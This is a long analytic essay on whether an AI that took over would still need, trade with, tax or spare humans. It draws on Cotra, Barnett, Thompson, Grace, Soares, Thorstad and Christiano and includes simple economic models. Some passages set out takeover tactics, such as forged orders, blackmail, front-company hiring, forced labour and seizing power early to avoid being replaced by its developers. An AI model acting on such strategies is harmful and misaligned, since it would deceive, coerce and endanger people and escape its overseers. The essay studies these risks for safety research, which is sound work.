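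So an AI agent can find people to do physical jobs for it, and they may not be able to tell from the website's label whether they are working for a person or an AI. Mehta and Deshkumar found that RentAHuman labelled nearly every poster as human, including those using the software channels. But a few shop assistants and a website with many cancelled listings fall far short of a workforce that could maintain a power grid.

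### Pay, persuasion and threats

Before a takeover, an AI would not have to recruit the tens of millions of people who keep it running, because power companies, mines and chip factories already pay them. It would need to recruit people only for work that those companies wouldn't do, such as building a secret data centre. After a takeover, it would have to keep the whole workforce on the job. It could use pay, persuasion or threats to get labour, but the number of people involved affects how well each method works.

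To pay people, an AI needs money and a way to transfer it. It could earn the money, steal it or spend what its owner had given it, and it could hire through a front company so that workers never learned who was behind it. But banks can freeze accounts, and suspicious workers can quit or call the police. Hiring fifty builders this way might be feasible. Paying tens of millions of people after a takeover would be harder, because wages attract people only if there is something to buy. The AI would have to keep farms, clinics and shops running as well as chip factories, but in return its workers would have a reason to turn up and do the job properly.

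To persuade anyone, an AI would need a believable story and access to the right people. It could convince followers that it deserved to rule, or it could deceive people who would never knowingly help it. A forged order to a chip factory manager might redirect the work of thousands of employees without their knowing. Before a takeover, the AI might need to fool only a few people in key positions, though the deception would fail if someone rang head office to check. Deceiving a whole population for years would be much harder, since people talk to each other and some would see that the AI's promises weren't coming true. Real loyalty would last longer than deception, but the AI could count on it only from people it had won over.

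A threat works only if the AI can carry it out and can tell whether the victim has obeyed. Blackmailing one engineer with stolen messages might take only access to an email account. But each additional victim might report it, so secret threats suit small numbers. To threaten millions openly, the AI would need guards. If it didn't have enough robots for this, it would first have to pay or persuade people to do it.

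Threats are also a poor way to get skilled work. An AI that depends on a chip-factory engineer's unwritten knowledge may not notice when the engineer deliberately chooses a bad setting, and if it kills the engineer, it loses that knowledge. Cameras and earpieces would weaken the engineer's protection. Once the AI knew the job well enough to dictate every movement, it could spot mistakes more easily and replace anyone who refused.

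### When forced labour would make most sense

An AI would have more reason to force people to work during this stage than at any other. If no robot can do a job, forced labour doesn't have to be cheaper than a robot to be worthwhile. The work only has to be worth more than the cost of feeding and guarding the worker. Some work could be worth far more than that. If a storm brings down the line to a data centre, the people who can repair it are worth as much to the AI as all the computing it would lose without them.

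Forced labour on a large scale also requires the AI to have power over people before it can do without them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber people and control more resources. Such AIs might win a conflict without being able to design a fully automated economy.

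Forced labour could come earlier on a small scale. Cotra points out that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes very important. A misaligned AI might secretly use such a group to build the last things it needed for self-sufficiency. This happens in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario she cites.

But an AI that could safely wait might never need to force anyone. Companies are already trying to automate mines, chip factories and power stations because they expect to profit. If the AI cooperated, people would voluntarily build and pay for the machines that would replace human workers. It would have to seize power early only if waiting was risky, for instance because its developers were about to replace it with another system.

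Even then, the AI would have good reason to end forced labour as soon as it could, since every job a robot took over would leave one fewer person to feed, guard and worry about. It would put its captives to work building the machines to replace them. The last workers might be the easiest to replace. Lee observes that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. So a captive workforce of millions is more likely to last for some time than one of a thousand.

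Even a temporary need for human workers could last a lifetime. If robots improved as slowly as Lee expects, people enslaved in an early takeover might die before machines replaced them, and their children might take over their jobs. The takeover could prolong this need by destroying chip factories or killing people who knew how to run them. It could also shorten the need, since an AI in full control could put everyone to work on robots and ignore planning laws and safety rules.

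### Whom would this protect?

An AI that still needs people has a reason to keep enough of them alive and able to work. Cotra notes that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us", as the robots in *R.U.R.* nearly did. This makes early extinction unlikely if the AI understands its situation, but it could still happen by accident, for example if a war went further than the AI planned.

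An AI could need some people without needing everyone. Suppose 50 million people do the work on which the AI depends, and each of them relies on nine others for things like food, medical care and training. The AI would then have a reason to keep 500 million people alive, about 6% of the world's population. The ratio of nine to one is an assumption, and Lee thinks there might be hundreds of millions of essential workers. But under almost any such estimate, the AI's need for labour would give billions of people no protection.

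How much an AI needed someone would depend heavily on where they lived and what work they did. A technician at a Taiwanese chip factory would be hard to replace, and so would a miner at a quartz deposit that had no substitute. Lee stresses that such jobs are scattered, so an AI that needed ore from a mine in Chile would need someone at that mine. A retired teacher in a country that supplied nothing to the chain would have no such value to the AI.

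Uncertainty about which people an AI needed might protect others too. The chip industry buys from thousands of other businesses, and an AI that wasn't sure which of them it could do without would be wise to keep more of the economy going than it needed. But its estimates would improve as it learned, and each new robot would reduce the number of people it needed.

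## Could a powerful AI gain more by trading with people or taxing them than by removing them?

Once machines could do every essential job, an AI would no longer need human workers, but it might still profit from them. It could buy what people made, tax their output every year, or remove them and put machines on their land. Some economists think the AI could gain more by buying or taxing than by removing people, even if it gave no weight to their welfare.

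### Gains from trade

The usual hopeful argument starts from *comparative advantage*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other producers would, even if it is worse at making everything. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo used this idea to show that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at everything.

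Yudkowsky rejects the hopeful conclusion, but he gives a clear example of the principle in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) Two imaginary countries make hotdogs and buns:

| Country | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
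| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. But in the time it takes to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. Suppose Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia now works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

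If Freedonia were an AI and Sylvania were humanity, the AI would save an hour by trading with Sylvania instead of leaving it alone, but it might save more by seizing Sylvania's kitchens. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Ricardo's result assumes each side can choose to be left alone. In Ricardo's own example, England and Portugal traded cloth and wine. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient to divide the work in the same way, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on the dictator.

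Trade and conquest can also happen together. European colonists bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for centuries while taking most of their land. Trading made the colonists richer than staying away from the continent would have, but taking the land could make them richer still.

### Work that doesn't pay for food

Even where trade is voluntary, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a minimum wage. Yudkowsky uses the analogy of selling a billionaire a biscuit for $77. The billionaire would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. An AI would likewise pay no more for an hour of human work than the same work would cost from a machine. If that cost fell to ten cents, people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it would earn them at most ten cents an hour.

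The land that grows people's food would yield far more energy from solar panels than from wheat. A year's food for one person contains about 1,060 kWh and takes about 350 square metres of good wheat land to grow, somewhat more than a tennis court. According to The Conversation's *For efficient energy, do you want solar panels or biofuels?*, the most productive crops capture 2.4% to 3.7% of the sunlight that reaches them over a growing season, while panels may approach 20%.

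Iowa's largest solar farm generates 218,900 megawatt-hours a year on 1,000 acres, according to Ag Data News' *Should Farmers Plant Solar Panels or Corn?* At that rate, the 350 square metres would yield about 19,000 kWh a year, or 18 times the energy in the food. That is enough to run five humanoid robots day and night at 400 watts each. Even at half human speed, they would do 60 hours' worth of human work a day, while the person the plot could feed might do ten.

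This comparison counts only land. Panels, batteries and robots are expensive in 2026, which is why enslaved people would be cheaper than robots in many manual jobs. But if machines built more machines, those prices would fall and land would make up more of the total cost. The comparison also understates how much land people need, because it assumes they live on wheat alone. A diet with meat takes several times as much land.

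An AI that wanted electricity could start with land that grows crops for biofuel instead of food. Our World in Data estimates that these 32 million hectares now yield 1,400 terawatt-hours of fuel a year, and that solar panels there would yield about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. That is slightly more than the whole world generated in 2024.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, makes the general argument in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is the number of workers, K is the stock of buildings and machines, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

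wage = a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless K or A rises too. If *a* were 0.6 and AI multiplied the workforce by 1,000 while everything else stayed the same, wages would fall by 94%. New factories and better technology would push them back up, and Barnett thinks technology could keep wages high for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and the supply of land is fixed.

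In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers starved, and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. AI workers need only hardware and electricity, so they could keep competing at wages too low for a person to live on. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two-in-three chance before 2125. He did not derive these probabilities from the formula.

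### The case for continued human work

The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026, he supposes that AI is better than people at every job. In one example, an hour with a human doctor is worth $200, and an AI using a certain amount of computing power could provide an hour worth $1,000. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it to see patients would waste $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job.

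This works only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting the supply of people. Smith's main candidate is computing power, which AI needs and people don't. He cites Rock's law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that chips will stay scarce for reasons other than energy. If energy or land limited the supply of AI instead, AI and people would compete for it, and he accepts that "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He expects governments to prevent this, and in his 2026 introduction he recommends laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

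Steve Newman replies in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?) that this is no longer an economic argument, because it depends on politics to keep people alive. He adds that a less skilled worker can waste valuable inputs. If an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, nobody would let a human operate just to save computing power, and an AI could finish many jobs before anyone had explained them to a person. A commenter on the LessWrong post about horses asks what you would pay a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler could easily waste ingredients worth more than the help.

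Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, yet their number in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, by one commenter's figures. In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues that engines beat horses by roughly the same factor at everything, which left horses nothing to specialise in. AI's lead over people, by contrast, is likely to be uneven. If an AI could replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people could do economics while AIs wrote software.

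Tabarrok says people can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. He expects people to own the AIs and to spend much of their new income on things other people make or do, as they do now with restaurant meals and healthcare. He admits that none of this guarantees high wages. AI might make the things people produce so abundant that their prices fall faster than productivity rises. The outlook would also be worse if robots improved greatly while AI's intelligence stagnated, because robots of roughly human ability could replace workers without bringing the inventions that make everyone richer.

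An AI takeover would undermine much of both arguments. Smith relies on governments that could restrain AI companies, and Tabarrok relies on human owners who could pay human waiters. An AI that had seized power would answer to no government, and if it was indifferent to people, it would not prefer human service. AI might still be better at some tasks than others after a takeover, but if it could redesign its own workforce, it could build a machine for whatever people still did relatively well. Smith lists AI gaining ownership of its "means of production" as a danger that his essay sets aside.

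### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the common argument that a superintelligence probably wouldn't trade with humanity because humans don't trade with ants. Her *We don't trade with ants* (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks. A million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day. Grace guesses that they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners in America cost about $35 an hour.

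People couldn't get this work by force, since killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. The deal fails because nobody can explain it to the ants. The ants might also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. An AI wouldn't have this problem with people, who can discuss terms and remember what they agreed to.

Even someone with no useful skills could agree to move. If people could offer ants honey in the garden in return for leaving the kitchen, both sides would be better off than when people use poison. Similarly, an AI building on the site of a town might use fewer resources by offering the residents new homes than by fighting them.

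Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. Ants can do many things that humans can't, but AI systems will probably be able to do everything that humans do.

An advanced AI could also replace its human trading partners with better ones, by turning the land and metal that people use into robots that follow its instructions at once and take no share of the output. Humans can't replace ants this way, because they can't make a machine as small and capable as an ant to clean a pipe. People can talk to an AI, so a deal is possible, but the AI would still compare that deal with what the robots could do. Grace's argument is therefore strongest for favours that take people little effort, such as moving out of the way, and for the years before machines can do everything.

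Trust is also a problem for both sides. Even if people kept their promises to an AI, they might have no way to make a much stronger AI keep its promises to them.

### Stealing, taxing and patience

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, first circulated in 2025 and revised in June 2026, the economist Henry Thompson asks what would happen if an AI could take whatever it liked. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. In his first case, governments can still punish the AI. Each later case leaves people worse off.

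Sanctions deter theft if people would really impose them. The government could fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access, but doing so costs money. If a theft does $10 million of damage and punishing it costs $2 million, the AI should expect punishment and buy the zinc instead. If punishment would cost $50 million, people would do better to put up with the theft, so the AI can steal without expecting punishment.

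Suppose next that the AI is too strong to punish, but has rivals that are just as strong. People can then move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that takes everything loses its producers, so it has a reason to "skim", taking enough to profit but too little to drive people away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can leave and the AIs don't agree to take everything.

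People might also have nowhere to go. Thompson then relies on what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a ruler's stake in its subjects' future output, which gives it a reason not to ruin them. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, but one who means to rule it for years leaves seed for next year's crop. Thompson's AI compares two plans:

- It can tax people, taking *T* in every period.
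- It can steal everything once for a gain of *S*, and then take only *s* in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce little.

How the plans compare depends on the AI's *discount factor*, δ. This is what a unit of zinc due next period is worth to it now, so an AI with δ = 0.9 values 100 units next year as much as 90 today. The value of all future taxes is T/(1−δ), and the value of stealing is S + δs/(1−δ). Taxing is at least as good if

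δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The left side is the discounted loss from the lower production that follows stealing. With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the condition becomes 95δ ≥ 70, so δ must be at least 0.74. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 300 units and stealing 145. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing 105.

If each period lasts a year, someone with a discount factor of 0.74 is very impatient by human standards and would demand 36% interest to wait a year. Thompson expects a digital AI to be far more patient, because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire by leading them to steal from people instead of taxing them. But even an AI that could live indefinitely would heavily discount next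 year's taxes if it expected its developers or a rival to shut it down next month.

The same patience would lead Thompson's "rational slave-owner" to feed, heal and educate its slaves. Thompson adds that it would avoid torture that made them less productive, but this rules out only cruelty that reduces the owner's gains. The owner would not treat someone too old or ill to ever repay the cost of treatment.

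In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, since any surplus would be stolen. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. Suppose the zinc is worth 40 to the AI on delivery, and it could get 10 now by ignoring people and doing something else. It will still pay if it values 40 later at least as much as 10 now, which requires a discount factor of only 0.25. Thompson takes the idea from Peter Leeson's study of producers and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

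This last case is less convincing than the others. In the model, the AI can steal goods but can't force anyone to make them, although forcing people to work would be an obvious response if they refused to produce. The model also leaves out the effort people would save by taking the payment and delivering nothing.

### When the land is worth more than the taxes

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the AI in his analysis doesn't have the option of replacing people with machines. The following extension, which is original to this reference, adds that option.

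Suppose the AI takes everything people have, worth *S*, and pays a one-off cost *K* to remove them and install machines. From the next period on, the machines yield *R* per period after their own running costs. The value of this plan is

S − K + δR/(1−δ)

Keep Thompson's S, T and s at 100, 30 and 5, and let R = 50 and K = 400. The three plans are then worth:

| Discount factor | Tax people | Steal once | Replace people with machines |
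|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 105 | −250 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 145 | 150 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 | 4,650 |

An impatient AI steals from people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one removes them. With these numbers, the AI switches from taxing to removal at a discount factor of about 0.94, or an interest rate of 6% a year. It bears the removal cost K only once but gains the extra 20 units in every later period, so those gains count for more the further ahead it looks. For a sufficiently patient AI, K hardly matters and the choice depends on whether R is larger than T. If it is, the long life that Thompson expects to protect people would give the AI more reason to remove them.

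If R were 20, even a very patient AI would go on taxing. Thompson assumes in a footnote that people would remain worth taxing because of comparative advantage, since the AI would rather use its computing power for something like interstellar engineering than for making zinc. But even with that advantage, people might produce less zinc than simple machines would on the same land. The comparison between wheat and solar panels suggests that machines would produce far more once they were cheap. T would also be smaller than people's output, because the AI could tax only what they produced beyond their own subsistence.

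An AI with plenty of empty land would gain less by removing people. Suppose its machines would yield 50 per period on village land and 45 in a nearby desert, and it had only enough machines for one site. Clearing the village would gain it an extra 5 per period but lose it 30 in taxes, so it would build in the desert and keep taxing the village. Once the desert was full and the AI could build more machines, clearing the village would add the full 50, which is more than the 30 in taxes. Spare land can therefore protect people for as long as it lasts, which might not be long if the number of robot factories doubled every year.

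### What could people offer an AI that needs nothing?

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that doesn't want anything people own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that the victims of pollution can pay the polluter to stop if the deal is cheap enough to make and enforce. Thompson says that the more harm the AI did, the more reason people would have to find a way to pay it to stop.

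People might still have nothing to trade. Suppose an AI's cooling plants are about to ruin a river on which a million people depend, and the AI would lose one day of factory output by switching to cleaner plants. The people would give everything they had to save the river. But the AI could already take their land and copper if it wanted them, and its robots do more work than the people could.

To trade with a powerful AI, people would have to offer something it couldn't take or make for itself. A few might know the password to an old system or remember an event that nobody recorded. If the AI's goal required people's sincere opinions, it might trade for those. Most people would have nothing like this to offer. They could all promise not to obstruct the AI, but that promise would be valuable only if they could cause it trouble, and the AI would then be bargaining under threat.

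Enforcement would be difficult too. Once the AI had the password, people could not make it build the cleaner plants. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers so that subjects would invest more, and that an AI might do the same by committing to a fixed tax. But rulers do this to increase future revenue, and an AI that needed nothing from people would not have that reason.

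### Would AIs respect human property?

People who couldn't earn a living might still live on what they owned. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to drive wages down, perhaps below subsistence, but make most people much richer through investments, rents and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where citizens are about 6% of the workforce and receive a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. They run Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They admit that someone with no capital might starve, but think the risk is small in rich democracies.

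Ownership would change how R affects people in the extended model. If people owned the land and could enforce their rights, an AI that could earn 50 from it would have to pay them rent, and a higher R would make them richer. Without enforceable rights, a higher R would only give the AI more reason to evict them.

Barnett has argued that AIs would have self-interested reasons to respect human property. He doubts that one AI will hold all the power. If there are many AIs with different goals, each needs protection from the others, and a stable legal system provides it using fewer resources than constant fighting would. AIs that robbed humans would weaken the rules that protected their own wealth. Similarly, he says, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs would also become obsolete as newer models appeared,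 so they might want a rule that protected owners who could no longer compete.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI might well come to dominate, in which case it would need no legal system to protect it from others. Even if there were several, the AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, much as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without anyone concluding that he steals from his neighbours.

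They add that AIs might have ways to trust each other that people couldn't share. Two AIs might inspect each other's minds for dishonest intentions, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't check such a design well enough to know whether it would cheat them. The authors also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require human residents to obey the mice's decisions. They are confident that the humans would end up with the power, though they can't say when or how the arrangement would end.

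History supports their claim that property rules can exclude people for a long time. Courts in the American South enforced contracts and land titles between white citizens while treating enslaved people as property, and slave owners did not fear that their neighbours would enslave them. The comparison with 80-year-olds is weaker, because people hope to reach 80 themselves, while no AI will become human. Barnett's point about obsolete AIs partly answers this objection, but AIs could write a rule that protected older AIs and not people.

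His argument is more persuasive while human and AI property are hard to separate. If AIs held their wealth in the same banks and companies as human pension funds, cancelling the human claims could disrupt the AIs' own claims, and each AI would have to trust the others not to cancel its claims next. That protection would weaken as AIs moved their wealth into institutions they had built for themselves.

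## Would an AI with no use for people leave them alone?

An AI that gained nothing from people's labour, goods or taxes would have no reason to keep them, but it might have no reason to harm them either. Hardly anyone has a use for the penguins on a remote Antarctic island, and they mostly live undisturbed. Whether people could live that way beside a powerful AI depends on what it would gain by taking the land, matter and sunlight they need, and on how much damage it would do by accident.

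### Why it might ignore them

Earth would be a very small part of the resources available to an AI that could travel through space. Yudkowsky's essay on sunlight for MIRI puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The Sun is only eight light-minutes away and, as *On Eating the Sun* points out, contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years.

Machines need Earth less than people do. People need air, liquid water and mild temperatures, while solar panels work better in space, where there are no clouds or night. In 2015 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so plentiful that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

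Sparing people would also require an AI to give up very little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing their food takes far more sunlight than that, but even if people kept all the light that reaches the planet, the AI would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Taking the Earth as well as the Sun

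Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, answers this argument in a blog post called *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and to every other creature that can feel. He argues that it wouldn't have to choose between the Sun and the Earth, just as a mining company that finds a huge deposit in Canada doesn't close its small, profitable mine in Wales. The AI's decision would depend only on whether it could get more energy out of Earth's living things than it spent collecting it.

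Living things contain little energy compared with what the Sun supplies. In a 2016 paper, Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimated that plants and animals hold around 100 million joules per square metre of land. Each square metre receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, so burning everything alive on it would yield, once, about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. Over all the world's land, that comes to some 25 years of humanity's present energy use. An AI that had only Earth's power stations might want that energy badly, but one that had captured all the Sun's output would collect as much in about 40 microseconds.

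By then, people would be in more danger from what the AI did to the Sun. A *Dyson sphere* is a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star that catches nearly all its light. If the AI built one without leaving a gap for Earth, the planet would freeze and everyone would die. Leaving the gap would reduce the AI's energy by less than a billionth, but an AI that placed no value on people would gain nothing by doing so. Soares adds that people might build a rival AI, which would give the first one a reason to act against them even if it wanted nothing on Earth.

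Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the AI can always use more energy. He considers an AI that takes a few gigawatts and stops. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. This shows that companies want AIs that work hard, but an AI could work tirelessly to cure a disease and want nothing more once it had cured it. Yudkowsky also argues that training may give an AI a hundred different aims, and that one open-ended aim among them would be enough to make it want the whole Sun. This argument is stronger, though it rests on a guess about what training produces.

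### A mathematical model of indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's 2016 paper *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* turns the argument into a set of theorems. It divides the universe into *n* regions, each in some state, such as "forest" or "covered in solar panels". At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones.

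The agent scores the final state of the universe by adding up a score for each region:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent follows whichever plan leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same in every state. If people live in region *h*, an agent indifferent to *h* gives a thriving city there the same score as bare rock.

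The theorems depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, which is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it borrows and at some point yields extra. They prove three things about an agent that has a cheap lunch available in region *h* and enough spare resources to carry it out:

- If the agent is indifferent to *h*, at least one of its best plans takes resources from there. Another plan that leaves *h* alone might be just as good.
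- If the agent is indifferent to *h* and the extra resources would let it achieve a higher score elsewhere, every one of its best plans takes resources from *h*.
- If the agent cares a little about *h*, every best plan still takes resources from there as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the state of *h* could matter to it.

Suppose an AI can make 1,000 paperclips with its own wire, or 1,200 if it also melts down a village's fences. If it doesn't care about the village, it does best by taking the fences. It also takes them if it values an intact village as much as 50 paperclips, because the fences yield 200 more. If it values the intact village as much as 300 paperclips, it does better by leaving the fences alone.

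Losing the fences wouldn't kill the villagers, and the theorems show only that the agent takes something from the region, not how much. To show how far it might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which permanently turns it into an X, or spend one unit to switch a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than to others.

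If the agent gives region *h* no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere to improve, it burns every cell in *h* except perhaps one. If it gives *h* some weight, it turns the cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. Residents who liked their old pattern of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases.

### What the result depends on

This answers Tipler only for an agent like the one in the model, which always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real machine can do this, but they think a powerful AI with roughly similar aims would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

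The AI must also have a use for more resources. An agent that wanted exactly 100 1s and could make them elsewhere would have no reason to touch *h*. The AI must also gain more from the resources than it uses up in extracting them. MIRI's announcement of the research, *New paper* (2015), states this condition too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Earth easily meets it, since people already get far more out of its land and living things than they put in. If people resisted, the AI would have to use up more, but much less so if it had already taken over.

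The requirement for spare resources also matters, because an AI short of machines might leave a village alone for a while, as in the earlier desert example. In the model, only the final state counts, so an agent doesn't mind whether it takes a year or a century to get there. A real AI might.

### Do such theorems show that AI would be dangerous?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks power-seeking theorems show very little. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he accepts that an AI with no concern for people would probably treat them badly, but he doesn't find this surprising. He gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The theorems assume, without proving it, that an AI would care so little about people, and he wants to know why it would.

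An agent that does care a little faces a trade-off, and he points out that trade-offs are usually harmless. A government that moves money from one region to another drains resources from the first but hardly destroys it. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that it would often face trade-offs that ruined people and would judge them worthwhile. He also notes that somebody has to choose the weight of each region in the Bit Universe. If human designers gave their own region a large weight, the agent would move resources into it.

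A large weight wouldn't be enough if the agent valued the wrong thing. In the Bit Universe, the agent fills a favoured region with 1s whatever the residents want. Developers also train today's AI systems on examples and feedback rather than setting such weights directly, and they can't be sure what goals result.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that training may work better than this worry suggests. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. He takes this as evidence that capable AI systems interpret such instructions sensibly. But the exchange is a better test of the model's moral knowledge than of what would guide its actions if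 it had the power to act without constraint.

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an AI reach its goals from the claim that the AI would seek power by any means. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. This is a good reply to the argument that an AI would be ruthless because resources are useful to it. But it doesn't apply to an AI with no competing concern for people, which is the kind Soares is writing about.

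*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) takes a position between the two. Tarsney agrees that the 2016 theorems need special assumptions about regions and resources, so he uses a more general model of choice. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but the claim often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is a more reliable guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI able to decide whether to leave humanity alone would have that kind of power.

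### Killing people with waste heat

An AI could also kill people without taking anything from them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, says in a comment under Soares's post that he thinks an AI is more likely to wreck the climate with its industry than to block out the Sun.

Heat is the simplest example, since almost all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. People now use about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts), while Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, so the heat from their machines barely affects the average temperature of the planet. Suppose that an AI's factories run on nuclear fusion and release 12,000 TW, about 600 times as much as people do now and 10% as much as the absorbed sunlight. Earth then has to radiate 10% more energy into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured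 from absolute zero, so

new temperature = old temperature × 1.1^(1/4)

Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18°C), which is colder than its surface because much of the radiation comes from high in the atmosphere. Radiating 10% more heat would raise that temperature by a factor of 1.1^(1/4), to about 261 kelvin. This is a warming of roughly 6°C, about as much as the world has warmed since the last ice age. The estimate leaves out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably increase the warming.

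It takes just over nine doublings of energy use to reach this point:

| Doublings of energy use | Heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 0.7°C |
| 7 | 2% | 1.3°C |
| 8 | 4% | 2.6°C |
| 9 | 8% | 5.2°C |
| 10 | 17% | 10°C |

If robot factories doubled their energy use every year, the planet would be only slightly warmer after six years and perhaps unable to feed most people after ten. The oceans would delay the full warming by some years. A computer chip that runs at 70°C can tolerate outside air that is 6°C warmer, so the AI might have little reason of its own to stop.

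Energy from solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but the panels would need land. The AI could also move its industry into space or shade the Earth. Each of these measures would slow it down or use up materials, so an indifferent AI would take them only if it benefited in some other way.

### The price of sparing people

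Christiano accepts that an AI could kill people in this way, but argues that even a slight preference for their survival might prevent it. He guesses that killing everyone would increase the resources an AI eventually controls by between a billionth and a trillionth. The gap in the Dyson sphere falls within that range. He also guesses that keeping Earth fit for people would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. The AI would lose a little by waiting, because the universe is expanding and some distant galaxies would move out of reach.

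A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things that matter little to most of them, such as protecting obscure species or honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano argues that an AI would spare people if it cared about their survival even that much. The third theorem from 2016 involves the same comparison. A slight concern for the people in region *h* doesn't save them if the agent gains more elsewhere, but it may be enough if the gain is only a billionth of everything the agent will ever have.

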